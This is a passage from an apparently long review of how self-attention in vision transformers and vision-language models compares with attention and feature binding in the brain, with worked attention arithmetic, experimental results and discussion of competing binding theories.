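To measure how much of this gain came from using the picture, Chodavarapu repeated the first test with a plain grey image. Training raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy without the picture from 39.2 to 44.6 per cent, more than it raised accuracy with the picture. The real picture had added 8.8 percentage points on spatial questions before training but added nothing afterwards. LLaVA-1.5 had mostly learned to guess better from the wording, whereas LLaVA-NeXT relied more on the picture after training.

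The CV-Bench gains came mainly from spatial training questions. Training on those alone raised accuracy by 6.9, 24.3 and 4.9 points in the three models, while training on the other kinds of question raised it by 0, 3.3 and 2.3. LLaVA-NeXT's learning also generalized beyond the words it was trained to answer with. When only "left" and "right" were correct answers in training, its accuracy on questions about "above" and "below" still rose by 13.4 points, about two thirds of the gain from full spatial training.

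The hard negatives may have contributed little. In one comparison, LLaVA-1.5 scored 51.3 per cent on the first test after training on the right answers alone and 51.5 per cent after training with the full method. The full method did not help either LLaVA model on the colour questions, which come closest to testing whether a model binds a feature to the right object. Accuracy fell from 73.3 to 72.4 per cent in LLaVA-1.5 and stayed at 79.0 per cent in LLaVA-NeXT.

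## Attention in neural networks and in brains

The search heads in vision-language models attend to objects one after another, much as feature integration theory says people do. But "attention" means different things in the two fields. In a transformer, it is a formula for mixing tokens, while in psychology and neuroscience it covers many processes that favour some information over the rest. Lindsay (2020), in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, describes what they share as the flexible control of limited computational resources. Joint processing could therefore need one kind of attention and not the other.

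### One step of self-attention

A self-attention layer uses three learned matrices to convert each token into three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. If Q, K and V contain these lists for all tokens, one token per row, the layer's output is

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

where d is the length of a query or key. The product QKᵀ compares every query with every key by multiplying their matching numbers and adding the results. Softmax turns each token's scores into weights that sum to one, and the token's output is the weighted sum of all the values. Dividing by √d stops the scores from growing just because the lists are long.

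Suppose an image has three patches, each represented by a token with two numbers, one for stripes and one for a curved edge. Patch A is the middle of a striped ball, B is the rim of the same ball, and C is the rim of a plain ball. To keep the arithmetic short, each token serves as its own query, key and value. The query of A is (2, 0), so its dot products with the three keys are 4, 4 and 0. Dividing by √2 gives 2.83, 2.83 and 0, and softmax turns these into the weights in the first row.

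| Patch | Token (stripes, curve) | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C | Output (stripes, curve) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.03 | (1.94, 0.51) |
| B | (2, 1) | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.04 | (1.92, 0.68) |
| C | (0, 1) | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | (1.20, 0.80) |

Attention lets every patch receive information from every other patch in a single step, whereas a convolutional layer combines only neighbours. Patch A has no curved edge, but its output contains 0.51 of curve evidence, nearly all of it from the rim of the same ball. The mixing also wrongly gives C, which belongs to a plain ball, 1.20 of stripe evidence, mostly because C's curved edge matches B's. The network adds the output to the original token, so C keeps its own features, but a later layer could still mistake the plain ball for a striped one.

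The product of query and key also lets features at two places interact. Leave C unchanged, and add or remove the stripes in A and B. The curve evidence in A's output is then:

| | B plain | B striped |
|---|---|---|
| A plain | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| A striped | 0.11 | 0.51 |

Stripes in B raise A's curve evidence by about 0.4 if A is striped and have no effect if A is plain, so the interaction contrast is about 0.4. (A plain A has a query of zeros, which gives all three patches the same weight.)

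In a trained network, queries and keys come from different matrices, so a patch need not attend most to patches like itself. If the query contains the amount of stripes and the key the amount of curve, the score is the amount of stripes in one patch multiplied by the amount of curve in another, like the product term in the conjunctive formula. Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, analysed the combined query and key matrices of many vision transformers. Early layers favoured similar tokens more than later layers did, especially in networks trained to classify. Pan and colleagues point out that attending to dissimilar tokens can provide useful context.

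### Attention in the brain

Spatial attention favours a place. In a typical experiment, people look at a central point while a cue indicates where a pattern will probably appear, and they judge the pattern less accurately if it appears elsewhere. Their eyes stay still, so the difference must come from how the brain processes the image. Feature-based attention favours a colour, orientation or other feature wherever it occurs. Object-based attention selects a whole object with all its features (Salehi, Lei and colleagues, 2026, *Modeling attention and binding in the brain through bidirectional recurrent gating*).

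According to Lindsay's review, a neuron typically fires 20 to 30 per cent more when an animal attends to the part of the image that the neuron responds to. This increase is larger in later visual areas. With attention, firing also varies less from trial to trial. When an animal attends to a feature instead of a place, neurons that prefer that feature fire more across the whole visual field, and those that prefer very different features fire less. Researchers often describe such effects as changes in gain, meaning that attention multiplies a neuron's response.

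Stimuli also compete. In one influential account, divisive normalisation, a neuron's response depends on its own input divided by the total input to its neighbours. A simple version is

response = 100 × gD / (10 + gD + D′)

where D is the input from one stimulus, D′ the input from its competitor, and g the gain from attention. If both inputs are 10 and g is 1, each stimulus produces a response of 33. If attention doubles the gain of the first, its response rises to 50 and the other's falls to 25, although the image has not changed.

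The signals that direct attention come partly from the frontal eye field, an area at the front of the brain that also controls eye movements. Stimulating it too weakly to move the eyes has effects similar to those of spatial attention. The lateral intraparietal area, in the parietal lobe, responds to conspicuous objects even when they are irrelevant to the task. Inactivating the superior colliculus, a deeper structure, can impair attention.

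Attention also changes over time. A sudden flash affects spatial attention for about 80 to 130 milliseconds after it appears. People move their eyes several times a second and tend not to look straight back at a place they have just examined, so the brain must keep some record of where they have looked.

Attention may also bind features. In *Solving the binding problem* (2023), Roelfsema argues that the neurons representing an object's features form a group by raising their firing rates together, without needing to fire in synchrony. This could work for only one object at a time, because if the neurons for two objects all raised their rates, the rates wouldn't show which neurons belonged to which object.

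### How the two differ

| | Attention in the brain | Self-attention in a vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| What it selects | a place, feature or object | no single target: every token weights all tokens |
| What sets the goal | the current task, as well as conspicuous stimuli | the image and the trained weights |
| Capacity | limited | each token's weights sum to one, but every token has its own set |
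| Serial selection | yes, when attention moves between places | no, a layer updates all tokens at once |
| Feedback | from later areas to earlier ones | none within a single pass |

Softmax resembles divisive normalisation because it also divides by a total, so a higher score for one token lowers the weights of the others. But softmax normalises the weights separately for each query in each head. A layer with 256 patches and 12 attention heads therefore has 3,072 separate sets of weights, and a patch with a low weight in one set can have a high weight in another. The layer also adds its output to its input tokens, so even a patch that no other patch attends to remains available to the next layer.

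The right-hand column of the table describes a network that receives only an image. In a vision-language model, the words of a question can attend to image tokens, so the question sets a goal. Each word the model generates also depends on its earlier output, which allows it to handle objects one at a time. In a common design, however, the image encoder finishes before the question has any effect, so the question affects which image tokens the model uses but not how they were encoded. In people, a goal changes responses in the visual areas of the brain.

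### Grouping or selection

Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023) argue in *Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention* that self-attention is misnamed. The formula measures how well tokens match and moves each token towards those it matches, which makes similar tokens more alike. They add that a vision transformer has no feedback, so it could at most imitate the part of human attention that depends only on the stimulus.

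They tested several families of vision transformers on 1,800 images, each with four rows of figures that alternated between two groups. The groups differed in one feature, such as hue or size. For each channel of a layer's attention output, they compared the average activity for the two groups:

grouping index = |A₁ − A₂| / (A₁ + A₂)

In a standard vision transformer, the average index was above 0.2 in every layer and above 0.6 for hue in the first layer. An index of 0.6 means one group produced four times as much activity as the other. But a channel that responds to red would score high for red and blue figures even if each patch attended only to itself. The index shows that the output distinguishes the two groups, which is weaker evidence for grouping than the formula itself.

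In a second test, they used grids of 49 items in which one item had a different colour, orientation or size. They averaged a layer's attention output over all channels, checked whether the peak lay on the odd item, masked the peak if it did not, and repeated this up to 100 times. Choosing locations at random would find the odd item in about 40 per cent of images. The attention output did better for colour than for orientation and size, on which the standard vision transformer was mostly at chance. In photographs containing one unusual object, nearly all the models gave the most weight to something else.

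This is good evidence that self-attention does not automatically highlight whatever stands out. It is weaker evidence that the networks lack the information, because an average over hundreds of channels can hide an item that a few channels represent strongly. The networks also had not learned to look for odd items. GPT-4o, however, found uniquely coloured digits equally well at every set size, so a system built on self-attention can show pop-out in its answers.

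Newer studies support the idea of grouping but suggest it involves more than low-level similarity. In *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (2026), Adeli, Ahn and colleagues asked 72 students to look at a dot in the centre of a photograph and say whether a second dot was on the same object. The students were right 90 per cent of the time. They answered fastest when both dots were close together on one object. Greater distance between the dots slowed them when the dots were on the same object but made little difference when they were on different objects.

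Adeli and colleagues then trained a small classifier to make the same judgement from a network's representations of the two patches.

| Network | How it learned | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 transformer | images without labels | 91.9% |
| DINOv3 ConvNeXt | training derived from a DINOv3 transformer | 86.7% |
| MAE transformer | reconstructing hidden patches | 80.7% |
| Supervised transformers | labels | 70.6–72.2% |
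| Supervised ConvNeXts | labels | 60.0–67.4% |

All the transformers use self-attention, yet they differ by about 20 percentage points. A ConvNeXt, a convolutional network without self-attention, beat most of them after training based on DINOv3. Grouping therefore depends heavily on training, and a network can represent it without self-attention. These results may understate the supervised transformers, because Adeli and colleagues used only the last layer. In a supervised transformer, Li and colleagues found the strongest same-object signal about 40 per cent of the way through the layers, where a probe reached 84.2 per cent on their test. MAE reached only 76.3 per cent, little better than always answering "different".

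Li and colleagues also found that probes that multiply the activity of two patches are better at detecting whether the patches belong to the same object than probes that add it, as expected if query-key products use the same signal. Removing this signal from a network's activity made the network worse at later tasks, so the network seems to use it.

Distance weakens this grouping in both people and the networks Singal tested. Nearby patches usually look alike, so any system that groups by similarity would show some decline with distance. Similarity explains less well why the probes confuse objects of the same class. A classifier that used only the similarity between two patches' activity showed a deficit of about 5 to 6 percentage points for such objects, less than half that of the trained probe. The networks seem to have learned to group patches partly by the kind of object they show.

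### Adding memory and feedback

If self-attention differs from attention in the brain because it lacks memory and feedback, adding them should make the two more alike. Morgan, Albanna and Herman (2025) tested this in *A recurrent vision transformer shows signatures of primate visual attention*. Their network saw seven images in sequence. The second contained a cue, and the fourth showed four striped patterns, one of which might later rotate. The network had to report any rotation and learned only from rewards for correct decisions. It multiplied the queries, keys and values computed from the current image by its memory of earlier images.

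When the cue was fully reliable, the network detected about 50 per cent of 10-degree rotations at the cued place and about 15 per cent elsewhere. The difference mostly disappeared when the cue was uninformative. Attention stayed on the cued place during a blank image, spread out when the patterns appeared, and began to return just before the moment a rotation could occur. Changing the attention weights at that moment changed the answers, while changing them during the cue had little effect. Morgan and colleagues compare this with experiments in which researchers stimulated the superior colliculus of monkeys.

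The same architecture showed no cueing effect when it learned from correct answers instead of rewards. Versions that added memory to the current image or treated memory as extra tokens showed weaker effects. Feedback alone therefore did not produce the full set of effects, which also depended on multiplication and the training method. The whole model has only four patches, one for each pattern, so although it shows that self-attention can support primate-like selection, it does not test ordinary vision transformers.

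Salehi and colleagues obtained a wider range of effects from a convolutional network with feedback, in which attention maps from one step multiply the features in the next. In one task, the network was given the name of a digit and marked that digit in a cluttered image with 83 per cent accuracy. *Modulatory feedback determines attentional object segmentation* (Papale, Williford and colleagues, 2025) describes another network that uses feedback to separate objects and shift attention. Goal-directed selection therefore does not require self-attention.

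### Attention weights and human gaze

Comparisons with eye movements test whether networks emphasise the same parts of an image as people. For *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026), Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues recorded where 49 people looked in 200 photographs. Some described the whole scene, and others described what a person in it was paying attention to. The researchers trained four captioning models on the same tasks. Each paired a convolutional or transformer image encoder with a text decoder that was either a transformer or an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network.

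| Text decoder | Match with gaze, as a share of the match between people | Correlation between maps for the two tasks |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 81–89% | 0.75–0.77 |
| Transformer | 47–74% | 0.34–0.35 |
| People | 100% | 0.66 |

The high percentages are less impressive than they look, because one person's gaze map correlated with another's at only about 0.25 to 0.27. The transformers did worse even though Christian and colleagues picked the one attention head out of 32 that best matched people. The LSTM models matched gaze best, but they changed their attention less between tasks than people did, while the transformers changed it more. So a model can match human gaze by emphasising regions that are informative for almost any task, such as faces, without adjusting to the goal as people do.

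### Does joint processing need attention?

According to feature integration theory, people need attention to combine separable features. The main evidence is that conjunctions are hard to find among many distractors, but this difficulty may have another cause. Rosenholtz's *Visual Attention in Crisis* argues that away from the centre of gaze, the visual system keeps only summary statistics of fairly large regions. It illustrates this with computer-generated images that have the same statistics as a search display. One image contained a white vertical bar even though the original display had none, because the statistics did not fully preserve which colour went with which orientation.

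On this view, hard conjunction searches result from a loss of information in peripheral vision, not a lack of attention. This also explains why people can identify a conjunction while doing a second task if the display contains only two well-separated items. The conjunction is the same as in the search, and the second task takes up attention, but the display has no clutter.

Scholte and de Haan (2025), in *Beyond binding*, question whether vision faces a binding problem. The problem arises only if the brain first separates colour, shape and movement, and they argue that it doesn't. Many neurons respond to several features at once. In a study of more than 300 stroke patients, they found no consistent link between difficulties with any of eight visual features and damage to particular brain areas. They also argue that features occur together in predictable ways in nature, so the visual system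 can learn common combinations directly, as deep networks do. In their view, illusory conjunctions occur when brief displays of arbitrary combinations violate these regularities.

The success of deep networks is the weakest part of this argument. A classifier can assign one label to a photograph of one main object without identifying which object is red, so its accuracy is little evidence about binding. Scholte and de Haan themselves note that these networks can't maintain a stable representation of an object that is temporarily hidden.

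There is also direct evidence of binding errors in people who have plenty of time to look. Arnold (2026), in *Suggestions that there is no visual binding problem ignore evidence*, describes a display in which red and green dots move in opposite directions, and each colour's direction at the edges is the reverse of its direction in the centre. People who look at the centre can misperceive the outer dots as moving in the same direction as the central dots of the same colour. The display is still artificial. Arnold also points out that the stroke study did link poor motion perception to damage in two areas involved in integrating visual information.

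Scholte and de Haan have since taken a narrower position in a 2026 reply, also called *Beyond binding*, to Roelfsema and Serre's *Feature binding in biological and artificial vision* (2026). They describe Roelfsema and Serre as holding that perceiving coherent objects generally requires binding across separate feature maps. Scholte and de Haan now say that binding requires attention and feedback when objects are hidden or cluttered, or when the task involves a relation, such as whose hand is visible. The two sides therefore mainly disagree about ordinary scenes, where Scholte and de Haan maintain that many combinations can be read directly from the first pass of activity through the visual system.

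A third proposal is that the two mechanisms handle different conjunctions. In *Fast and Flexible Conjunction Coding in Biological and Artificial Vision*, Taylor suggests that familiar conjunctions have fixed detectors, which combine single features in one pass. Unfamiliar conjunctions need recurrent processing, which is slower but can combine any features. This would explain why people recognise common objects at a glance but struggle with arbitrary combinations of colours and letters. These are hypotheses from a research project plan, not findings. An advantage for familiar conjunctions would support the proposal only if it exceeded the advantage for their separate features.

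### Binding errors as a test

Vision-language models make binding errors even though self-attention mixes information from the whole image in every layer. If joint processing needs attention, this kind of self-attention is evidently not enough for reliable binding. The errors otherwise fit feature integration theory. GPT-4v described pairs of objects more accurately when each pair was in a separate image, and training a model to point to objects one by one made it more reliable. But models can also use position codes to match colours with shapes for several objects without attending to them in sequence. Selecting objects one at a time may therefore reduce interference in these networks without being essential for binding.

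The same errors contradict Scholte and de Haan's earlier claim that deep networks have no binding problem. Their later position fits the errors better, because most of the failures involved arbitrary colours and shapes. A fair test would need natural scenes, but in such scenes a model can often answer without binding. For example, if a picture contains a banana and a strawberry, a model that registers only the objects can answer correctly that the banana is yellow. If the picture instead shows a red banana and a yellow strawberry, and the model still answers that the banana is yellow, it is relying on what usually goes together. If a model does well only on familiar combinations, that supports the claim that models rely largely on regularities, but it also means the model does not bind reliably.

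Under the proposal of fixed and recurrent coding, a single pass should handle familiar combinations and fail on new ones. The performance of the Qwen2.5-VL version that searched without pointing is evidence against this, because it also found single targets whose combination of colour and shape had never been a target in training. But the combinations may have been familiar from the model's earlier training, so the result is not decisive.

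Position codes are a more serious problem for applying this proposal to transformers, because they work without a fixed detector for each pair or a loop back to earlier layers. Each layer can use the results of the one below, so depth partly replaces the repeated steps of a recurrent network. A brain might need recurrence for the same task because it lacks an operation that compares all places at once.

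### What an attention map leaves out

An attention map shows the softmax weight one token gives to each part of an image. It doesn't show how much each patch contributes, which is the patch's weight times its value. A patch with a large weight and a value near zero adds almost nothing. So if a classifier recognises a striped ball and its map highlights both the stripes and the rim, this doesn't establish that the network combined them.

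An attention map doesn't show why a patch received its weight either, because the query may have matched the patch's content, its position or both. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) separates these possibilities by splitting each token into a position part and a content part, then finding the pairs of directions in queries and keys that make two tokens interact. Researchers also use "attention map" for different things. Mehrani and Tsotsos analysed the output of the attention step, whereas many published maps are made by tracing the weights back through several layers from one chosen token.

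Even a complete record of attention weights and values would not show whether the processing is conjunctive. For example, two networks could each have a summary token that always gives half its weight to the middle of the image and half to the edge. Stripes in the middle and a curved edge each have a value of 4, so each feature contributes 2 to the total. The first network uses the total as its score. The second subtracts 2 and replaces negative results with zero, so its score is positive only when both features are present.

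| Image | Attention weights | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Stripes only | 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Curved edge only | 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Both features | 0.5, 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Interaction contrast | | 0 | 2 |

The two networks have identical attention maps, but only the second processes the features conjunctively, and it does so after the attention step. Features can also interact within the attention step, as they did in the three-patch example, but detecting this required varying the stripes in A and B independently. The map for a single image would have shown A's weight of 0.49 on B, but not that this weight depended on both patches having stripes.
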